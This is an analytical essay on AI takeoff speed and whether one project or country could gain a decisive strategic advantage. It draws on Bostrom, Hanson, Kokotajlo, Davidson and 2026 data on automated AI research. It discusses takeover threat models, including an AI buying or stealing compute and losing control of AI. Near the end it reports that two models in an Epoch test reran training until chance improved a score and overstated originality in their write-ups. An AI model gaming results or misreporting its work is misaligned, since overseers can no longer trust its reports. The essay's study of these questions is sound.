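Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the local scenario, as Hanson describes it, one small team with very few resources by world standards has an AI that becomes better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined and takes over within days to months. He says the scenario reminds him of a comic-book villain's plot.

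He gives 15 reasons to doubt it that bear on all three premises. Most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and most economic progress does not come from basic research, so an isolated team would miss a great deal. In 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to how well it worked, and better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. This makes it less likely that one secret design would beat all others. He also denies that intelligence is vastly more useful for research than for other work.

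The passage is short, and Hanson defends few of these reasons in detail. One reader complained that the works he cites are much less conclusive than he makes them sound, and Luke Muehlhauser, who considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, agreed. The claim about design has also held up poorly, since the transformer appeared the year after the book came out and made a very large difference. But Google did not keep the transformer secret, which fits Hanson's picture of innovation much better than Yudkowsky's.

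In 2013, Yudkowsky still thought a local takeoff was more likely than a global one, mainly because he expected the gains to be very large. He also allowed that the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide between them. For example, a government might give one project so much money and computing power that nobody else could keep up.

### Was Britain a local takeoff?

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, but Hanson argues in a blog post, *Britain Was Too Small*, that it was not a takeoff in one country that the rest of the world later joined. He quotes an article from the *American Economic Review* that models Britain's trade under different trade barriers to see what would have happened.

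British income per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s. In the model, it would have risen by only 5% if Britain had faced high trade barriers everywhere, perhaps because France had won the wars between them and cut Britain off from foreign markets. Losing the Americas alone would have mattered much less, since Britain could have bought cotton, sugar, corn and timber elsewhere.

Without trade, productivity would have suffered less than income. It grew by about 0.4% a year with trade and would have grown by 0.22% without it, which compounds over 90 years to about 43% and 22%. British inventors would therefore have kept making progress at around half the speed, but most people would hardly have noticed that progress in their incomes.

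Hanson concludes that the Industrial Revolution happened to Western Europe as a whole. Britain started it but did not gain much compared with its neighbours, while Western Europe gained a lot compared with everyone else. The figures he quotes support only part of this conclusion, that Britain was too small to do it alone. The trade in the model also includes Africa, the Near East and South Asia, which supplied materials and bought British goods without becoming rich at the same time, so a takeoff may depend on a region that does not gain from it.

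The precedent counts against the first premise, because even the leading industrial country needed a great deal from outside. But it may apply less to an AI that is improving its own software. A cotton mill needs cotton and customers every week, while such an AI might need only the chips and electricity it already has, at least until it has made all the improvements those chips allow.

### A local takeoff need not happen in one place

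In these arguments "local" describes an organisation. It is easy to read it as a spot on the map, and the two often differ:

| | Machines mostly in one region | Machines in many regions |
|---|---|---|
| One project takes off | A laboratory with a single large campus | A company with data centres on several continents |
| The wider economy takes off | Thousands of firms crowded around the same few cities | Firms and users all over the world |

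Good saw the problem before he wrote his famous paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that America and Russia might build the first two intelligent machines, and that the machines could hold a summit by satellite and decide to join together. If they communicated closely enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or two. A takeoff in this joint machine would be as local as possible in Sandberg's sense, yet it would happen in both America and Russia.

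A local takeoff, in which one project pulls ahead of all the others, could still be spread across several countries. The researchers might be in San Francisco and the machines in Texas, Finland and Malaysia. This is more plausible now that Google has trained a model across four regions of the United States. An AI that bought or stole computing power, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, would also take it wherever it was available. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion, decline to assume that early AIs will be in one place. Even if we knew that one project would win, we would not know which governments could switch off part of it.

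A global takeoff would not necessarily spread its benefits evenly. In Yudkowsky's global scenario, AIs all over the world trade improvements with each other, but human brains can't install them. He compares people in that world to a country whose laws keep out foreign investment, which can stay poor for a very long time while its neighbours grow rich.

Very fast growth could make the economy more geographically concentrated. Hanson expects it to discourage long-distance transport, because a cargo that spends a month at sea would arrive in an economy that had doubled since it left, so producers would want to be near their customers. He imagines billions of tiny robots working in a space the size of a skyscraper, at rents that most people could never afford.

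Even a slower takeoff could leave large gaps between regions. Suppose two regions are equally rich, and AI raises growth to 20% a year in one of them ten years before it does in the other. If the second region grows by 3% a year during those ten years, the first will be about 4.6 times as rich by the end of them. If both then grow at 20%, that ratio will stay the same.

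## How long a lead must last to matter

How much it matters who reaches advanced AI first depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff. Suppose one project gets there six months before anyone else. If the takeoff lasts a week, that project will have superintelligence before its nearest rival's takeoff begins. If it lasts twenty years, the two will go through nearly all of it at the same time.

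Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, estimates whether one project would get far ahead by comparing its lead with the length of the takeoff. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, he thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would be taking off at once. In a slow one, lasting decades or centuries, he thinks several projects probably would be. In a moderate one, lasting months or years, either is possible.

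The leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate the world. Bostrom defines this advantage by what the leader could do, so a project could have it and never use it.

### Leads in past races

To see how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Months until the other had it |
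|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

The median gap is 20 months. Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and the gaps depend on what counts as catching up. The gap in human spaceflight, for example, is one month if a short flight into space counts and ten months if it must reach orbit.

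Even the long leads did not bring world domination. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, while the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. America might have achieved more if it had been willing to use the bombs again, but it had very few of them at first.

Software may be a better comparison, because a rival doesn't have to build a new industry to copy it. Bostrom's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered two of its main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Outsiders didn't know Britain was ahead, and they might not notice a secret lead in AI either.

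Bostrom describes imitation as a headwind that slows the leader and helps everyone behind. But a project that falls too far behind might become unable to understand or use the leader's discoveries. A project run mostly by AI might also leak less than today's companies do, because it would have fewer unhappy employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

### What six months is worth

A six-month lead is normally worth six months of progress. But if reaching advanced AI immediately makes the leader's research ten times faster, the leader will make five years of ordinary progress in the six months before the follower reaches the same point.

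If the follower's research then speeds up tenfold too, the gap stops growing. The follower is still five years of ordinary progress behind, but it can now make that much progress in six months.

Leaks can let the follower catch up. Suppose it immediately learns a fifth of what the leader discovers, and none of this duplicates its own work. While the leader makes ten months of progress each month, the follower makes one month's worth itself and gets two more from leaks. It reaches advanced AI after two months instead of six, and at that point the leader is 20 months of progress ahead. The follower then makes 12 months of progress each month, ten from its own work and two from leaks, while the leader still makes ten, so it catches up ten months later.

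| What happens after the leader reaches advanced AI | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 5 years | 9.5 years |
| The follower speeds up at the same point | 5 years | 5 years |
| The follower speeds up, and a fifth of the leader's ideas leak | 1 year | none |

(The gaps are in ordinary progress, at the speed of research before the takeoff.)

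A real takeoff would probably keep accelerating, which makes a lead worth more. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do. The project then needs only three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival even reached the crossover, even though the two takeoffs had overlapped for six months.

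He also gives an equation for a takeoff in which improvements keep getting easier:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Here, I is the AI's capability and c is the effort people put into improving it. People alone would double the capability every 18 months. The crossover is the point at which I equals c, and the next doubling after it takes 7.5 months. Just under 18 months after the crossover, the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was then.

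Solving the equation for a follower shows that even a small delay could leave it far behind. When the leader has improved a thousandfold since its crossover, a follower six months behind has improved only about fourfold, one a month behind 25-fold, and one a week behind about a hundredfold.

These huge gaps come from assuming that improvements keep getting easier. If each AI's capability instead doubled every 7.5 months, a six-month lead would keep the leader about 1.7 times as capable as the follower. Bostrom offers the equation only as an illustration and notes that physical limits would eventually stop such growth.

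### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get such an advantage even without a sudden takeoff. He assumed the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance at 30% or more.

His evidence comes from military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. So a 30-year lead has often been enough to take over the world since the Industrial Revolution. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, or about four months if it becomes 100 times faster.

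Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its machines secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and skilled people. Kokotajlo thinks one AI company could keep its secrets better than a whole economy could. He also expects leaks and spying to continue at roughly their usual pace while research accelerates. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

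He imagines a leader whose one-year lead shrinks to six months partway through the takeoff, and says those six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. At the speeds he assumes, they would be worth only 5 to 50 years. They would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later identified a more serious problem, which was that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If everyone has ideas ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead.

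In the six-month example, if both projects keep all their discoveries secret, the leader stays six months ahead by the calendar, and those months become worth five years of ordinary progress. But if public research speeds up both projects at the same moment, the follower stays six months of ordinary progress behind, which it can now cover in 18 days. In a gradual takeoff, most ideas would probably come from outside the leading project.

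Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong but still thought a lead of four months to three years would be enough if a project could keep it. He suggested that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. That makes the share of research done in secret at least as important as the length of the lead.

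### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In 2025 Tom Davidson asked whether a country could gain a decisive advantage peacefully, by growing until it produced nearly all of the world's output. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow by 3% a year. The larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up to doubling every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it will have doubled seven more times and be 128 times as large.

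This works only if growth keeps accelerating and each economy's growth depends on its own size. But countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks the leader, or a group of allies, would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its main allies already produce close to that share.

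He thinks AI could take the United States past half of world output on its own. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If America's output grew by a similar factor relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 70%. The comparison is loose because Britain took four centuries and gained a large empire along the way.

The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Davidson is least sure about this. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German factories using American AI to make new robots, for example, would learn how to make them. To keep this knowledge at home, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks it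 most likely that a group of allies would do this by extending today's chip controls.

#### Would copying keep up?

Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion that followed. He argued that if a country's research runs at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers still need months or years to take apart its products and learn to make them, by which time the products are obsolete. Davidson replied that the foreigners would have AI too, and he saw no reason for AI to speed up inventing more than copying.

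Kokotajlo was imagining one country with superintelligence and others with much weaker AI, whereas Davidson had assumed that everyone's AI would be fairly close in capability. Davidson accepted that with a six-month lead in a very fast takeoff, copying might be too slow to matter. But he expected followers to catch up if AI software was no longer improving quickly while factories still took years to build.

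Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson pointed out that it could refuse a bad deal with the leader and wait six months to work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find a way around ASML, perhaps by buying the company, stealing its data or hiring away its staff. ASML could perhaps wait out a six-month lead, but probably not a lead of several years.

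Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that the United States can't dominate Russia or North Korea, because both have nuclear weapons, even though its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would eventually have the technology to destroy or block an enemy's weapons. If so, the leader would need to outgrow the rest of the world and then stay ahead long enough to neutralize those weapons.

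#### A simulation of head starts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the think tank RAND, simulated two competing economies over 20 years. The leader gets a head start in AI technology, in using it and in hardware, and this advantage begins to fade after 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Because nobody knows how strongly AI, investment and learning will reinforce each other, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. These are the results when investment responds quickly:

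| Head start | Gap tends to close | Leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly affects whether the gap tends to close, which depends on the feedback in each simulated economy. In 96% of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, a lead in technology made the technology gap grow faster.

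The percentages depend on which values Sytsma allowed, so they aren't forecasts. The number for how a technology gap affects its own growth could range from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Someone who thinks such positive feedback is unlikely should expect far fewer extreme gaps.

The simulation also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Moderate restrictions on the leader's chips and supplies prevented a hundredfold gap in two-thirds of the runs without self-feeding technology, but in only 6% of the runs with it.

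### The case that there is no race to win

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that being first usually matters very little. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but every developed country now has electricity and cars. Early computers came from Britain and America, and most advanced chips now come from Taiwan. None of these technologies gave its first developers lasting power over everyone else.

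Alexander thinks people remember the race for the atomic bomb because a country either has the bomb or doesn't. Most military technology is more like the stealth bomber, where a country that is behind has slightly worse planes. He expects AI to be like this too, so that a country two years behind would have a somewhat worse model. In a sudden takeoff, though, a country six months behind could find that its rival has fusion power and starships. He doubts that anyone could keep control of an AI that changed so quickly, so the country that won such a race might not benefit.

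This is a good argument against assuming that every lead is decisive. But it leaves out the cases between ordinary technology and an overnight takeoff, and Kokotajlo's is one of them. The fleets of 1850 became obsolete through a series of improvements, without any single invention like the bomb. If progress became ten times faster, Alexander's two-year gap would equal 20 years of progress at the old rate, a much bigger disadvantage than having a slightly worse plane.

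Paul Christiano made a similar objection in a reply to Bostrom that appears in Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. He argued that a small group with better technology usually still does less research than everyone else combined, so larger groups overtake it. He estimated that a team spending $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. AI budgets are much larger now than in 2014, and a project spending $100 billion would need to become only about 100 times as productive to reach the same output.

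### How quickly AI spreads now

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a direct measure of how quickly AI spreads. The best ones are mostly Chinese, and the estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary with the test:

| Source | What the tests measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 |
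| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 |

The British figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the two autumn figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

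American companies have adopted these models widely. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by two US House committees. The report found that in August, 60% of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the figure also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

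Price is a major reason American companies build on Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb built a customer-service agent with Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". The coding company Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

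So the country with the best models doesn't automatically get all the customers, even at home. A leader that relied on sales to pay for its next model could lose revenue to a cheaper rival several months behind. But these companies are choosing models for customer service and programming, where a slightly worse model is often good enough. In a military contest or a race to improve AI itself, the best model could be worth much more than 30 times the price.

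Governments can also slow the spread. The committees' chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". A ban would reduce sales of Chinese models, but it wouldn't make it harder for Chinese developers to learn from American ones.

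Today's lag between leading companies and followers could be a poor predictor of the lag during a takeoff. Followers catch up partly by studying models that leading companies release, and a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might stop releasing anything. If that company's research became ten times faster and copying still took seven months, the follower would be almost six years of ordinary progress behind.

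### Seven months against 28

By October 2026, 357 forecasters had contributed to Metaculus's estimate of 28.1 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. The table compares that interval with today's leads. It shows how far through the interval a leader would be when a rival seven months behind reached weak AGI, if progress were steady, and includes both ends of the forecasters' range.

| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | Leader's progress when the rival starts |
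|---|---|
| 8.45 | 83% |
| 28.1 | 25% |
| 117 | 6% |

A seven-month lead could be decisive even in a takeoff lasting more than two years. On the middle estimate, the leader's and follower's takeoffs would overlap for 21 months. But if the takeoff were as uneven as in Bostrom's example, with three-quarters of the time spent reaching the crossover, the follower would reach the crossover only as the leader achieved superintelligence.

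The 28-month estimate also starts from a weak AGI, which may be less capable than advanced AI. If so, the time from advanced AI to superintelligence would be shorter than 28 months, and a seven-month lead would cover a larger share of it.

Other Metaculus answers are hard to reconcile with this one. Forecasters expect weak AGI in September 2027. Adding 28 months puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their date for the first fully general AI. Different people answered each question, and the stricter definition of general AI includes physical tasks with a robot, which may explain some of the difference. A much smaller group of 35 expected the world economy to be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI. That is fast by today's standards but far too slow for a country to outgrow the rest of the world within a few years.

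### What other countries can do

Most countries have no realistic chance of being first. A 2025 model of AI geopolitics covers what middle powers, meaning countries weaker than the United States and China, could do if the two superpowers raced to superintelligence without any agreement to limit it. In the model, the race has three likely outcomes: one side wins a decisive advantage, people lose control of the AI, or a losing superpower starts a war to stop its rival.

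A middle power could ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy known in the model as the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the ally wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. If the chances of these were 50%, 70% and 80%, for example, the wager would succeed only 28% of the time. Even if it did succeed, the middle power would have no protection if its ally later turned against it.

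The model assumes that access to the best AI decides almost everything. In a longer takeoff, middle powers would have more leverage, because the leader would still need Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and foreign workers. Governments could also tax the new factories on their territory. But they would have to use this leverage while the leader still depended on them, and that dependence might last only months.

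## Which inputs drive a takeoff, and where they are

The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage over a leading AI project only while it needs new chips. If the project's AI could keep improving on the chips it already had, it might not need more for months. Which countries matter in a takeoff therefore depends on what has to get better or more plentiful for AI to keep improving.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, describe three feedback loops:

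- the software loop, in which AI writes better AI software for existing chips
- the chip-technology loop, in which AI also designs better chips and better ways of making them
- the chip-production loop, in which AI and robots also build more factories, power stations and robots

The loops would probably start in this order, because AI can already do some research but robots can't yet build a factory. A loop too weak to sustain a takeoff alone could still contribute to one. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to another 0.6 units through software, 0.3 through chip technology and 0.3 through chip production. With software alone, the k in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy is 0.6, and progress stops after 2.5 units in total. Better chips raise k to 0.9 and the total to ten. Adding more factories raises k to 1.2, and the total has no limit. If the real numbers were like these, nobody could take off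 on software alone, and a country able to block the factories could stop the takeoff.

### Better software on the same chips

The software loop starts when a company's models do much of its AI research. They find better methods, which let the same chips run more copies of a model or a more capable one, and these then do more research. The delays are short because nobody has to build new hardware. A small experiment takes hours or days, and a large training run takes months.

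Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. If AI does all the research, and research effort grows in proportion to software, each doubling of software multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(1 − 1/r). The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a month.

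| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

Over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, a modest change in r separates a takeoff of a few months from one of more than four years. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 because nobody knows the true value. They estimate a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten.

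The software loop favours the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and most of the companies that could run the loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect power to be most concentrated in this case. A single company could run the whole loop with few partners, and outsiders would see little sign of it because no new factories or power stations would appear.

### A chip's route through five countries

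Better chips need many more partners. The table lists the main places that a frontier AI chip depends on.

| Stage | Main country | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Nvidia's and Google's designs, and the software that engineers use to draw them |
| Materials | Japan | Over half of the world's silicon wafers, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that hold the pattern |
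| Printing machines | Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the finest patterns |
| Fabrication and packaging | Taiwan | TSMC's factories |
| Memory | South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung |

Any of six countries could stop the production of Nvidia's chips: the United States, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea. Nvidia designs the chips in California. Taiwan's TSMC prints each design onto a wafer that probably came from Japan, using a Dutch machine with German mirrors and an American light source. Other machines, mostly American and Japanese, add and remove layers of material. This takes several months. TSMC then packages the chip with memory, much of it from South Korea, and other companies build it into a server and ship it to a data centre, perhaps in Texas.

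However, chips keep working for years once installed. If Taiwan stopped all shipments, an American laboratory would keep its existing compute, but that compute would stop growing. At the world's recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, six months without new chips would leave the laboratory with about 45% less compute than it would otherwise have had. Despite this serious loss, the software loop could continue.

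The chip-technology loop can't avoid the supply chain in this way. In this loop, AI does the research that engineers at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now. Factories make the improved chips, the chips run more or better AI, and the AI designs the next generation of chips. Nvidia releases a new design about once a year. AI might cut the design work to days, but the chip would still spend months in the factory, and a design that needed new machines would take longer.

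Davidson and colleagues therefore expect this loop to be slower than the software loop and to spread power more widely, because companies in several countries each control something the others need. China would be in a weak position, since it can't buy ASML's best machines and makes few advanced chips itself. Its best hope would be for AI to find a way to make advanced chips on older equipment.

### More factories, power and robots

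In the chip-production loop, AI and robots dig the mines, build the power stations and chip factories, and make more robots. The new chips run more AI, which directs more robots. A chip factory now takes two to four years to build, so the first rounds would be slow. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar guess that fully automated industry could double about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as the technology improved. Even if growth never sped up, doubling every year would make industry about a thousand times larger in a decade.

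China has the larger industrial base. It produces about 28% of the world's manufactured goods by value, compared with 17% for the United States, and generates more than twice as much electricity. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined and nearly nine times as many as American factories.

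The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. How long this advantage would last depends on how much faster China could build. If American compute doubled every year, China would catch up after 8.4 years if its own compute doubled every nine months, or after 2.8 years if it doubled every six months. In either case, a software takeoff that finished within a year would be over before China caught up.

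China's factories might also help less than these comparisons imply. A country that can build power stations and robots faster than anyone else still can't run more AI without chips. China's industrial base would matter most if AI solved its chip problem early, or if American companies ran short of electricity.

Davidson and colleagues expect power to be most widely spread in this loop, because many companies and countries would take part. Gulf states, for example, have cheap energy, money and governments that can approve large projects quickly. Governments would also have more time to respond. Unlike an algorithm, a factory is something they can see, tax or refuse to connect to the grid.

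### Can software take off without more chips?

AI research needs ideas, people or AIs to carry them out, and compute to test them. If compute is the scarcest, a million automated researchers would mostly wait for chips, and progress would depend on how fast Taiwan could make more. If ideas are the scarcest, automated researchers could remove the limit, and the leading company would hardly need more chips from Taiwan.

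Past discoveries are mixed evidence on whether software alone could drive a takeoff. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, reviews earlier advances in AI methods and reports some small experiments. The team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so researchers could not simply have found them in small models and scaled them up. The team therefore thinks a takeoff based on software alone would be harder than it seems.

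In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett studied 36 innovations that went into the language models LLaMA 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that used significant compute, the amount needed doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that a cap on compute alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

Both could be right if most improvements need little compute and a few very important ones need a lot. A software loop could then run for a while on the improvements that need little. The yearly doubling is also hard to interpret, since companies may have used more compute for experiments simply because they had more.

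#### Longer tasks

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that continues, the horizon will reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around October 2028.

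METR's standard tasks are easier to mark than most research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and drawn mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. In November METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. When it asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

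Figures from inside a laboratory are lower. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Their time horizon on this work is therefore perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Success varied widely with the kind of work, and agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

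In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's measure are badly misleading. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. But the agents were still improving quickly by other measures. They completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

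Longer time horizons show that AI can supply more of the labour in research, but not how much that labour is worth without more chips. The failures on judgement suggest that choosing what to work on is still a limit.

#### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Anthropic based the estimate, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on Slack messages and other internal records.

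The 26% measures how much of the work AI does, and little can be learned from it about compute. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Some kinds of work also matter more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. An AI could take over most of the engineering while people still had to come up with the research ideas.

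A November study of Anthropic is more informative about chips. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and found that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

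This is good evidence that research can speed up without a matching speed-up in the supply of chips. It doesn't show that research can speed up with no new chips at all, which the software loop requires, because growth in compute at the old rate could still have been essential.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company as a whole sped up far less. Both could be true if AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before. Or the staff may have overestimated their gains.

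In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck ahead. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors.

#### What researchers would give up

OpenAI's survey of its own researchers allows a rough comparison of the value of compute and staff. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

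Suppose a team's output is compute^a × staff^b. If losing 30% of its compute would reduce output as much as losing 40% of its staff, then 0.7^a = 0.6^b, and a is about 1.4 times b. If the exponents add up to 1, they are about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for staff. Douglas and Verstyuk estimated 0.2 and 0.8 from 2017 data. A survey about hypothetical trades is weak evidence, but it supports the suspicion that compute now contributes much more to a frontier laboratory's output than it did in those older estimates.

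Automated researchers would increase competition for chips, because they also run on chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

#### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could also come up with the ideas. Epoch gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

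OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how original the results were.

Compute doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since both models wasted some of what they had. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method during training, did not fully match it either, so carrying out a good idea was also difficult. But this is only one task, and a person might have failed at it too, since most researchers don't invent an important training method on request.

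AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that other limits may stay hidden until research runs into them. For example, few people realised how much progress would depend on good environments for models to practise in until those environments proved useful.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI working alone is short of judgement, and that people working with AI are increasingly short of compute. If models acquire the judgement, compute will probably become their main limit too. A software takeoff in one company would then be possible only if better software can still get much more out of each chip.

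### *AI 2027* as a worked example

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario of a software takeoff. It mainly follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

In the story, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government then merges the country's AI research and starts concentrating its chips at a huge site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, on the east coast. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By the autumn, OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's compute and is only two months ahead.

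The starting guesses were close to China's actual share of compute and its actual lag. But Chinese developers are still separate, competing companies.

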